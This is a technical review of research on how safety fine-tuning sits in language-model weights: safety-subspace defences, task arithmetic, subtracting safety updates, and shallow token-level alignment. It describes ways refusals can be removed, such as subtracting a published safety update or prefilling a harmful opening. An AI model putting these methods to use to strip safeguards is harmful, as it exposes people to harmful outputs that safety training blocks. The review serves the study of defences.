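Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, ran the original model on about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers and found the 32 leading directions of each matrix's output. If $U_C$ contains these directions, the update becomes

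$$\Delta=(I-U_CU_C^{\top})BA$$

so fine-tuning cannot change the output along any of them. Llama-2-chat-7B gave no harmful answers to the test prompts before fine-tuning on Alpaca. Afterwards, the harmful share was 31.7% with ordinary LoRA at rank 32 and 4.4% with SaLoRA. In a separate run on commonsense questions, SaLoRA scored 62.3% and LoRA 60.5%.

However, SaLoRA scored this well only when $A$ and $B$ started from special values calculated from the task's data. With LoRA's usual starting values, it did worse than plain LoRA. Li and colleagues suspect that the restriction interferes with learning, which would make sense if ordinary tasks also need the blocked directions. To explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety, they assume that harmless prompts activate the safety-relevant weights, and prove that the resulting gradients then overlap with those weights. If that assumption holds,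 updates from tasks unrelated to safety do not naturally stay outside the safety directions, and SaLoRA has to force them out.

AsFT, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, starts from the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned counterpart. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|(I-C)\Delta\|^2$$

Here $C$ projects onto the alignment direction and $\Delta$ is the new fine-tuning update. Yang and colleagues justify the penalty by measuring how far they could move a model before it became unsafe. They could move Llama 2 about 13 times as far in the alignment direction as in a harmful one, and Gemma 2 about 67 times as far. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, mostly news classification but 10% harmful. With AsFT, the model answered 4.0% of new malicious requests unsafely, compared with 17.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and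 accuracy was 84.3% in both cases.

This success may have little to do with the alignment direction. If $C$ exempts only one of the 16.8 million dimensions of a 4,096 by 4,096 update, the penalty applies to almost the whole update and works much like a limit on its size. If $C$ instead projects onto all the columns of a full-rank difference matrix, the penalty is always zero. Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, penalising only movement along the alignment direction, and harmful answers stayed frequent, but restricting one dimension out of millions would be expected to do nothing. Exempting a random direction instead of the alignment direction would be a more informative control.

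Their finding that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction has a similar weakness. The average cosine was 0.0006, but the typical cosine between two random directions in a single matrix of this size is only 0.0002.

Two other methods start from the premise that safety and other abilities are mixed together. AlignGuard-LoRA, which Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) present in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, splits each LoRA update into an "alignment-critical" part and a task part, then penalises the two differently. It takes the critical directions from the Fisher information matrix,

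$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla L\,\nabla L^{\top}\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss on the new task. The leading eigenvectors of $F$ are the directions in which small changes affect this loss most. Das and colleagues found that even small movements along them made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and they report up to 50% less deterioration in safety with their method. Yet $F$ contains no information about safety. If the directions that matter most to an ordinary task also matter to refusals, they fail the second requirement.

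*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looks for safety directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally stands for one concept. The paper's method, SAILS, selects the features that differ most between safe and unsafe answers and uses their directions as starting values for LoRA's matrix $B$.

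One paper proves that the difference between the average activity for safe and unsafe answers recovers an $r$-dimensional safety subspace with an error of exactly $\sqrt{r-1}$, while an ideal autoencoder can bring the error close to zero. The paper attributes this gap to entanglement, but the gap appears even without entanglement. If two safety concepts have the perpendicular directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the average difference might be $(1,1)$, and one vector can't span a plane. The autoencoder result also assumes that each safety concept already has its own clean feature.

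With SAILS, Gemma-2-9B answered 99.6% of test prompts safely, compared with 92.4% with ordinary LoRA. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, starting in the chosen subspace gave 96.8%, and adding a penalty to keep the model's activity there lowered this to 95.2%. Wang and colleagues note that the subspace shifts during training. The features were therefore a good starting point for training, but they did not confine the finished safety update to that subspace.

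### Testing useful and harmful updates together

None of these defences compares safety updates and ordinary updates in the same subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues made this comparison in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5. They took the leading output directions of each developer's alignment update. For the two Llama models, they also report results for safety-only updates that they trained themselves.

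They then fine-tuned each aligned or safety-tuned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems (useful), 4,000 harmful answers (harmful), and a mixture with 20% harmful data (contaminated). They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having another model rate answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5.

In the first experiment, they kept only the part of the useful or harmful update that lay in the chosen subspace. As controls, they repeated this with randomly chosen singular directions of the same alignment update and with the directions of a random matrix. All three subspaces retained about the same amount of energy, which grew in proportion to the number of directions. A quarter of the directions held about a quarter of the energy for both useful and harmful updates, so the first requirement was not met.

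The leading directions did have a larger effect on behaviour. In Llama 2 7B, harmful fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41. Keeping only the part in the top quarter of directions gave 2.34, which is 36% of the full rise. Doing the same calculation for every model gives the following shares, with the first control for comparison:

| Model | Gain in usefulness: top quarter | Random quarter | Rise in harmfulness: top quarter | Random quarter |
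|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training, useful or harmful, is especially effective in the leading directions. The results for the two smallest models fit this well. In the three larger models, the leading directions favoured harmful training more than useful training. This could reflect something specific to safety, but it could also be noise. Accuracy in these models rose by only 0.07 to 0.11 and is published to two decimal places, so a change of 0.01 in a published figure shifts a share of that gain by 9 to 14 percentage points.

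The second experiment tried to clean the contaminated update by removing its component along the leading alignment directions. If harm had directions of its own, harmfulness should have fallen faster than usefulness. But they fell together, and removing the leading directions reduced usefulness more than removing random ones. The tables for this experiment are labeled as showing results with the directions kept, and the numbers fit that label better than they fit the text. In Llama 2 7B, half of the directions preserved about half of the gain in accuracy and a third of the rise in harmfulness, but half of the random directions did equally well.

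The third experiment did not assume that the alignment update contained the right directions. It compared the leading directions of several updates with one another. Let $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ hold the output directions that account for a chosen share of the energy in two updates, $k_V$ directions in one and $k_W$ in the other. The mode subspace overlap is

$$\text{MSO}=\frac{\|Q_V^{\top}Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

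The overlap measure is 0 when the two sets are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. For random sets, it would be about $\max(k_V,k_W)/d$, or 0.10 for two sets of 410 directions in 4,096 dimensions. Reversing an update doesn't affect the measure, because $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$ have the same singular directions. If alignment taught refusals in certain directions and harmful training undid them there, the two updates should overlap strongly.

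All the pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped the most. The alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any of the five models. In the safety-tuned models, the safety update was closer to the mathematics update than to the harmful one.

Several checks support these results:

- **Single layers.** Restricting the projections to one layer at a time, for ten layers of the smallest Qwen model, did not separate safety from useful learning.
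- **Preference training.** The pattern was the same in a Llama 3.2 1B model that they had safety-tuned with DPO instead of SFT.
- **General ability and over-refusal.** In two Qwen models, scores on a broad knowledge test barely moved across the projections, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%. The changes in harmfulness therefore did not come from a broken model or one that refuses everything.

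### What the null result leaves open

The leading directions of an update can miss a separable safety part. Suppose an update contains a skill of strength 3 along the output direction $(1,0)$ and refusals of strength 1 along $(0.6,0.8)$, and the two are triggered by perpendicular inputs. The leading singular direction is about $(0.998,0.055)$. Removing it eliminates 99.7% of the skill's energy and 41% of the refusals', so refusals appear inseparable from the skill. Yet removing $(0,1)$ would eliminate 64% of the refusals' energy and none of the skill's. The singular value decomposition doesn't isolate this direction because it ranks directions by size alone.

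Ponkshe and colleagues also worked on the output side of each matrix, whereas Mou and colleagues compared input directions. These two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a skill update is $ab^{\top}$ and a refusal update is $ac^{\top}$, with $b$ and $c$ perpendicular. Both updates push the output along $a$, so they overlap completely on the output side. They don't overlap on the input side, so anyone who knew $c$ could remove the refusals without harming the skill. Safety training might well work like this, sending harmful requests towards phrases that the model already uses elsewhere.

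The overlap experiment also has a confounding factor. The useful and harmful updates started from the same aligned weights and used the same training settings, which could make them look alike, while the alignment update came from a developer's much longer process. This doesn't explain the result for the safety-tuned models, where the useful update was closest to the safety update. But those models' safety training was weak, so their safety updates are a poor place to look for safety directions. The training lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own alignment had brought it down to 1.74.

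Ponkshe and colleagues limit their claim to linear subspaces of open models. They accept that adding or removing one direction in a model's internal activity can switch refusals on or off, but they regard this as control over one model, which does not imply a stable set of weight directions reserved for safety. Their results are also compatible with LoX, because a few leading directions can be enough to produce refusals even if those directions make every kind of training more effective.

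Their experiments rule out, at least for these five models, a safety subspace that anybody could identify from the largest directions of an alignment update and use as a filter.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would learn the subspace from labelled contrasts and then try it on updates that played no part in choosing it. From one starting model, researchers would train a dozen or more safety updates with different refusal wordings, data sources and random seeds, each paired with a run without the safety data. They would also train a range of skills, such as mathematics, coding and translation, with the same settings. Using half of the updates, they would look for directions $v$ that make

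$$\frac{v^{\top}Av}{v^{\top}Bv}$$

as large as possible, where $A$ is the average of $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ over the safety updates and $B$ is the same average over the skills. In the two-dimensional example above, this picks out $(0,1)$. Replacing $\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ with $\Delta^{\top}\Delta$ would test the input side.

The subspace has to be tested on the half of the updates that weren't used to find it, because some subspace will almost certainly fit the first half. Ten skill updates of rank 16 occupy at most 160 output directions in a 4,096-wide matrix, which leaves more than 3,900 perpendicular to all of them. If safety has directions of its own, new safety updates should fall mostly inside the subspace and new skill updates mostly outside it. Removing the component inside the subspace should then weaken refusals but leave skills intact. If Ponkshe and colleagues are right, the separation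 should disappear on the new updates, or removing that component should damage both refusals and skills.

The researchers should repeat the procedure with coding in place of safety. If coding separates just as cleanly, the directions would reflect a general tendency of different training data to change the weights in different ways, rather than anything specific to safety.

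## Subtracting an update and what then changes in behaviour

Suppose a developer teaches a base model to refuse harmful requests, then teaches it to code, and publishes the weights from before and after each stage. An observer can then calculate the safety update exactly and subtract it from the final weights. The resulting model's behaviour is harder to predict, because a network multiplies its weights together and the effect of one change therefore depends on the others.

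### The cross term

A network with two weights computes $f=w_2w_1x$. In the base model, $w_1=2$ and $w_2=3$, so an input of 1 gives an output of 6. Safety training adds 0.5 to $w_1$ and subtracts 1 from $w_2$. Later training on a skill adds 1 to each weight.

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety change | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| With the safety change | 2.5 × 2 = 5 | 3.5 × 3 = 10.5 |
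| Effect of the safety change | −1 | −1.5 |

The safety change consists of the same two numbers in both columns, but its effect is half as large again once the skill is present. If $s_1,s_2$ are the safety changes and $k_1,k_2$ the skill changes, the effect in the right-hand column is

$$(s_1w_2+s_2w_1+s_1s_2)+(s_1k_2+s_2k_1)$$

The first bracket is the effect on the base, −1. The second is the cross term, $0.5\times1+(-1)\times1=-0.5$, which belongs to neither change alone.

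Small updates make small cross terms, but these accumulate with depth. In a chain of thirty weights that all equal 1, a safety change of 0.01 to each weight raises the output by 0.35. If training for a skill has already added 0.01 to each weight, the same safety change raises the output by 0.46.

The size of a weight change also predicts its effect poorly. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two versions of a 64-layer model trained with reinforcement learning for different goals in writing code. Their weights differed by similar amounts in nearly every layer. But when the researchers swapped layers between the versions, the middle 32 accounted for the whole difference in behaviour, and eight of those for about half.

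### Task arithmetic

Despite all this, simple sums of updates often work. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the practice of editing a model by adding and subtracting updates. Their task vector $\tau$ is the update to all of a model's weights at once, written as one long list. The edited model has weights

$$\theta=\theta_0+\lambda\tau$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model and $\lambda$ is a scale chosen on held-out data. At $\lambda=1$ this is the fine-tuned model. A negative $\lambda$ moves the weights away from the pretrained model in the opposite direction, which Ilharco and colleagues call negation.

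"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" used negation to make the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting change in weights, called a task vector, from the original weights lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity. Results on newer models have been less clear-cut. When Damirchi and colleagues subtracted a whole toxic update from Llama 2, toxicity barely fell.

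Negation subtracts an update from a model that never contained it. Someone removing safety training starts from a model that contains it along with other updates, so the results on addition are more relevant. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image tasks separately and added up the task vectors. Sums of two vectors kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best sum of all eight kept 91.2%. Subtracting one vector from the sum of eight leaves the sum of the other seven, so subtraction should work about as well. But each of these vectors came from its own training run starting from the same pretrained weights, whereas a developer's training stages usually follow one another.

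### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, stated the condition under which such sums work perfectly. Let $\tau_S$ be a safety update and $\tau_K$ a skill update, and let $D_S$ and $D_K$ be the sets of inputs that each concerns, with no input in both. The model is weight disentangled if, for any scales $a$ and $b$ in the range of interest,

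$$f(x;\theta_0+a\tau_S+b\tau_K)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+a\tau_S)&x\in D_S\\ f(x;\theta_0+b\tau_K)&x\in D_K\\ f(x;\theta_0)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Subtracting $\tau_S$ then does not change the model's output on coding prompts, but it restores the pretrained model's answers to harmful requests.

The condition concerns outputs, so testing it requires running the model. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often CLIP's prediction on one task changed when they added a second task's vector. Such changes were rare near the pretrained weights but became common when the researchers scaled the vectors beyond their trained size. A randomly initialised network did not meet the condition, so pretraining must produce this behaviour.

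### A theorem with two premises

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, derive disentanglement from two assumptions. The first is that training is linearised, meaning that the output changes in proportion to the weights:

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\tau^{\top}J(x)$$

Here $J(x)$ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight at $\theta_0$. In the two-weight network, $J=(3,2)$, so by the formula, the safety change shifts the output by $0.5\times3-1\times2=-0.5$ with or without the skill, because the cross term is gone. Linearity makes effects add up, but it doesn't confine them to the right inputs. To leave outputs on $D_K$ unchanged, $\tau_S^{\top}J(x)$ must also be zero for every $x$ in $D_K$.

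The second assumption, task-feature specialisation, supplies this. Liu and colleagues treat each column of a weight matrix as computing one feature. A feature belongs to a task if the model's output on that task's inputs responds to it, and specialisation means that no feature belongs to two tasks. The effect of the safety update on a coding prompt is a sum with one term per feature:

$$\tau_S^{\top}J(x)=\sum_k\langle(\tau_S)_k,\,J_k(x)\rangle$$

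Every term is about zero because at least one of its factors is. If feature $k$ belongs to safety, it doesn't belong to coding, so changing it barely affects the output on coding prompts and $J_k(x)$ is about zero. If it doesn't belong to safety, safety training should leave it nearly unchanged, so $(\tau_S)_k$ is about zero.

The second half of this argument also depends on linearity. It requires that a feature irrelevant to safety at the start stay irrelevant throughout training, as set out in the supplement to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*. The supplement also models training as plain gradient descent, in which a tiny gradient produces a tiny change. Language models are usually trained with optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its typical recent size. Under Adam, a weight with small but consistent gradients can move as far as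 any other.

### How well the premises fit safety training

Even the models in which task arithmetic works best don't behave linearly. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced fine-tuned CLIP models with their linear approximations, accuracy on the individual tasks was much lower. But training in the linear approximation from the start made subtracting the update more effective. In the largest model, subtraction reduced average accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, with the same accuracy on other images.

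Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment for safety in *EnchTable*. They calculated a safety update for Llama 3 8B and added it to a version of the model fine-tuned for code. When they trained the update in the linear approximation, the share of unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 2.9%. With an ordinarily trained update and the same scaling, it fell only to 63.7%, and coding ability declined more. If ordinary safety training were already close to linear, using the linear approximation should have made little difference.

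The evidence on whether neurons specialise in reasoning or safety is mixed. In support of specialisation, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that switching off the neurons most critical for reasoning badly damaged a model's reasoning but left its safety behaviour largely intact. Neurons that matter somewhat less to reasoning could still contribute to both.

*SAVeR²* (2026) describes a "safety tax", a drop in reasoning performance after safety training, which counts against the premise. In a disentangled model this drop would not occur, because mathematics problems lie outside $D_S$. Full fine-tuning on refusals reduced ability more than LoRA did in the models of Xue and Mirzasoleiman and of Mou and colleagues, so the premise may be closer to true for some training methods than for others.

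Liu and colleagues themselves write that specialisation "rarely holds" in pretrained models. They offer an indirect sign of it, namely that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly at right angles to one another. But two random columns of 768 numbers would typically be within about two degrees of a right angle, so this is weak evidence. Their remedy is a penalty during fine-tuning,

$$\|\Delta^{\top}\Delta-I\|_F^2$$

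which pushes the columns of each update towards right angles. In the largest CLIP model, with fine-tuning limited to the attention matrices, the penalty lowered accuracy on the tasks to be forgotten from 24.9% to 14.7%, while accuracy on other images fell by one point. It made no difference to updates trained in the linear approximation. A penalty like this can help a developer who wants separable updates, but it doesn't change updates that already exist.

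A more basic difficulty is that the definition requires different tasks to have inputs that don't overlap. Photographs of cars are easy to separate from handwritten digits, but a request for malicious code is both a coding prompt and a harmful request. Safety training is partly meant to change how the model uses its coding skill, yet the formula doesn't cover such an input. The model probably also needs features it uses for writing code to recognise that the request is harmful.

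### Training in sequence

A skill that a model learns after safety training is learned in its presence. Let $S$ be the safety update and $K_S$ the skill update learned on top of it. Subtraction gives

$$(\theta_0+S+K_S)-S=\theta_0+K_S$$

A model that had never had safety training would instead have the weights $\theta_0+K_0$, with $K_0$ the skill update learned directly from the base.

In the two-weight network, suppose the skill is producing an output of 12 and training adjusts only $w_1$. Training from the base weights, 2 and 3, raises $w_1$ to 4, since $4\times3=12$. Training from the safety-trained weights, 2.5 and 2, raises it to 6, since $6\times2=12$. Subtracting the safety change from this second model gives weights of 5.5 and 3 and an output of 16.5. The output is too high because the skill update raised $w_1$ further to compensate for the lower $w_2$, and subtracting the safety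 change restores $w_2$ without removing that compensation.

If both of the theorem's premises held exactly, the order would not matter, because safety training would leave nothing for the skill to compensate for. Real models do seem to compensate. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) altered a model's behaviour by changing the strength of one direction in some of its weight matrices, then fine-tuned the edited model. The old behaviour often came back, but fine-tuning reversed on average only 0.4% of the edit and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the edited direction than along random ones, but not in the way that would have undone the edit. Later layers can also offset a change without further training because, as *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) points out, the computation downstream of an edit stays active.

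*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) found signs of the same persistence in safety training. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three safety-trained chat models on ordinary instructions and compared each model's loss on individual examples before and after. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 on harmful text and between −0.47 and 0.86 on other kinds of text. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential regions of the weights without erasing it. The correlation alone can't establish this, because it would be 1 even if the model became equally more willing to produce every harmful text. Still, their method for restoring safety, which makes small, targeted weight changes, reduced harmful answers without making the models less useful.

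Later training stages can also change how safe a model is. Ai2 published checkpoints of its OLMo 3 models after each stage, so anyone can compute separate updates for SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, which add up exactly to the total update. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the checkpoints with harmful requests from the AILuminate benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of them. In the instruction-following branch, the figure was 4.8% after SFT but 9.8% at the end of training. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches they compared. Subtracting the SFT update from the final model would leave the DPO and reinforcement learning updates applied directly to the base model, although neither stage was trained on those weights.

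Only a second training run without the safety data produces the model that would have existed without that data, and having that model makes subtraction unnecessary.

### Different weights, same function

Subtraction also assumes that the weight at a given position plays the same role in both models. In the two-weight network, doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the safety-trained weights 2.5 and 2 compute the same function as 5 and 1. Subtracting the safety change from the first pair recovers the base weights, with an output of 6. Subtracting it from the second pair gives 4.5 and 2, with an output of 9.

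Such rearrangements are called parameter symmetries. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds: reordering the neurons in a layer, rescaling them, and flipping their signs. Whether the last two apply depends on the non-linear function between the layers. Reordering alone gives a layer of $n$ neurons $n!$ equivalent arrangements, which is over three million for ten neurons. Two models pretrained from different random starts are unlikely to end up with the same arrangement, so the difference between their weights mostly reflects mismatched neuron positions. A weight difference is therefore meaningful only between models with a shared history, such as a base model and its fine-tuned versions.

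Weight positions may not correspond perfectly even between models fine-tuned from the same base. Chaichana, Trachu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decom-Renorm-Merge* that fine-tuning can rearrange features, so that the same entry serves different purposes in two versions of one model. They rewrote the updates in a common set of directions before merging them. For five LoRA versions of Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an average accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 66.4% for plain task arithmetic and 90.5% for the separate models. But the common directions helped very little until they also rescaled each update's components, so the gain is not clear evidence that features had moved.

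Comparing outputs avoids the symmetry problem. For networks built entirely from smooth functions, Sarangi and colleagues prove that almost any $2q+1$ inputs are enough to tell whether two sets of $q$ weights compute the same function. A model with seven billion weights would require about 14 billion inputs.

### Adding and subtracting safety-related updates

*Task Vector Bases* (2025) reports that researchers have used negation to reduce toxicity, untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination. Most of the detailed safety measurements are of addition, because companies want to restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged. Wu and colleagues compared their method with RESTA, an earlier method based on plain task arithmetic, on three specialised versions of Llama 3 8B.

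| Model | Measure | Before | Plain task arithmetic | EnchTable, feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Unsafe answers | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Code | Test score | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Mathematics | Unsafe answers | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Mathematics | Test score | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Medicine | Unsafe answers | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2% |
| Medicine | Test score | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

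Plain addition made the first two models much safer but considerably reduced mathematical performance, and it made the medical model less safe. EnchTable trains its update in the linear approximation, then shrinks it most in the layers where the update's main directions overlap with those of the specialised training. As Wu and colleagues added more of the safety update to the code model, unsafe answers became rarer up to a point and then more common again, so the model's behaviour did not change in proportion to its weights.

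Some of the loss in general performance may come from what the update contains. *LSSF* (2026) obtains a safety update by subtracting a harmfully fine-tuned model's weights from an aligned model's. It describes this update as a mixture of a low-rank safety component and a component that impairs general tasks, and its method extracts and adds only the safety component.

Two updates can also interfere when they are nearly orthogonal. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to grade how harmful medical prompts were and another to refuse jailbreaks. The cosine similarity between the two updates was 0.011. They merged the models with equal weight using four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but accuracy at grading harm fell from 77.0% to at most 12.9%.

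The refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update in every layer, and Choudhary and colleagues consider this the main cause. When they trained the refusal model on less data, which made its update smaller, one merging method kept more of the grading ability (20.0%) but lost most of the refusals. Halving the grading update might itself cause some of the damage, but they did not test halving alone. The two tasks also share many inputs. One model is supposed to grade a harmful medical prompt and the other is supposed to refuse it, so no merged model could satisfy both.

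Perpendicular weight changes would not guarantee independence, even with separate inputs. In the two-weight network, a skill change of $(+2,+1)$ is perpendicular to the safety change of $(+0.5,-1)$, but the cross term is $0.5\times1+(-1)\times2=-1.5$, three times as large as in the original example.

Checking for side effects requires testing a model on more than the tasks it was trained on. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) examines abilities that fine-tuned models had picked up without direct training. Merging damaged both these and the trained abilities. Methods designed to reduce interference did the most harm, somewhat more of it to the untrained abilities. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that combined updates can produce behaviour that no simple linear model predicts. The same is true of edits that remove refusals, so researchers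 have to measure their side effects separately in each model.

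## What separability says about how deep safety training goes

The fact that someone can subtract a safety update and get a working model back doesn't show that safety training only added a thin layer to the base model. Whether an observer can work out an update depends largely on which files the developer has published. "Deep" also has at least four meanings, and safety training can be deep in one sense and shallow in another.

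### Four senses of depth

- **In the weights:** how large the update is and how many independent directions it uses.
- **In the response:** how many tokens into an answer the trained model still behaves differently from the base model.
- **In ability:** whether training removed the knowledge needed for a harmful answer, or left it in place and taught the model not to use it.
- **In time:** how well the trained behaviour survives further training.

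Full fine-tuning could change every weight in a model yet have only a shallow effect on its responses, making replies to harmful requests begin with "Sorry". Conversely, a base model whose developer filtered all text about pathogens out of the training data lacks knowledge of pathogens even though it has had no safety update.

### The argument from separability

The argument that separable safety is shallow safety has three premises:

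1. An observer can identify the safety update and subtract it.
2. An update that an observer can identify and subtract must be small or simple.
3. A small or simple update can change behaviour only superficially.

The first premise is true of a model's whole update, up to rounding, whenever the developer publishes both the base and the trained weights. It is mostly unproven for the safety part alone, and Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate safety subspace among the leading directions they examined.

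The second premise is false. Ai2 has published checkpoints from throughout training for some of its models. The difference between an early checkpoint and the final one contains nearly everything the model learned in between, and no change could go deeper. Whether an update can be identified also depends on which weights the observer has. If Moonshot AI published a base model for Kimi K3, outsiders could calculate K3's update within minutes, even though K3's weights would be the same as before.

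The premise is more plausible when the base weights are missing, because recovering them from several LoRA variants requires the updates to be low-rank. But the rank can still be fairly high. Three variants of a 4,096-wide matrix can determine the weights they started from even if each update has rank 1,365. Those starting weights may also have already had safety training.

Experiments on emergent misalignment contradict the third premise. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked one rank-one direction in each weight matrix during training on insecure code, which prevented misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A rank-one component in each matrix therefore apparently caused a change across many subjects. Rank limits how many directions a matrix acts on, but a single direction can matter for every prompt if later layers respond strongly to it.

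*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) suggests why such a narrow change has such broad effects. Giordani found a shared dimension in a model's internal activity that governs aligned behaviour, and both insecure code and misaligned answers activated it. On this reading, the fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training instead of teaching a new trait, and a small change is enough because it only has to weaken something the model already has. Training a base model on the same insecure code could test this. A base model has no safety training to erode, so a broad shift towards harmful answers would need another explanation.

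An update that is hard to separate isn't necessarily deep either. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used full fine-tuning to produce refusal updates whose stable rank was too high for any theorem to guarantee their recovery without the base. Yet every refusal in the training data began with the same short sentence, so the change in behaviour could have been very simple.

Separability does support a weaker conclusion. If the published files determine the weights from before safety training, an observer can recover any ability those weights had, so the developer can't rely on the update to keep those abilities from that observer. This concerns only the third sense of depth. Researchers still have to measure directly how the released model behaves in the middle of an answer or after further training.

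### The first few tokens

Most of the evidence that safety training is shallow concerns depth in the response. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so the model gives the harmful answer 45% of the time. If training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the rate falls to 0.09%. The model now looks safe, but once an answer has begun harmfully, it still continues that way 90% of the time.

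Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They compared each chat model with its base, token by token, on harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. They measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

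Making the base models begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, with no change to the weights. Pretraining had already taught these models how to continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make them start one. When the Llama chat model's answer was made to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with the first 40 tokens.

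Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example answers don't write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what comes after one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token. Its derivative with respect to that token's score, before the scores become probabilities, is

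$$p-1$$

If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the derivative is −0.98, a strong signal. The derivative is only −0.01 for the twentieth word if the model gives that word a probability of 0.99 because the sentence is already obviously a refusal. Lyu and colleagues prove that when the base model becomes almost certain of the continuation after some position, the gradients from later positions are close to zero at the start of training, for both SFT and DPO.

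Real models meet this condition only loosely. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but stayed far below 1. Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are high for ordinary language. A probability of 0.5 gives a derivative of −0.5, about half as strong as the signal from the opening word. The mechanism should therefore make training favour the opening while still affecting later tokens.

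*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different account, in which later tokens depend on a longer context and this dilutes their gradients whatever the training method. If position itself were the main obstacle, ordinary fine-tuning should have trouble teaching a model to refuse late in an answer.

Standard training doesn't seem to be limited to the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the cases, they cut the harmful answer off after between 1 and 100 tokens and trained the model to refuse from there. Afterwards, starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens led to a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time, and starting it with 40 did so only 4.5% of the time. A general measure of helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8%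 to 49.5%. Standard training reached the later positions once the correct token there was surprising to the model, which fits the explanation of Lyu and colleagues better.

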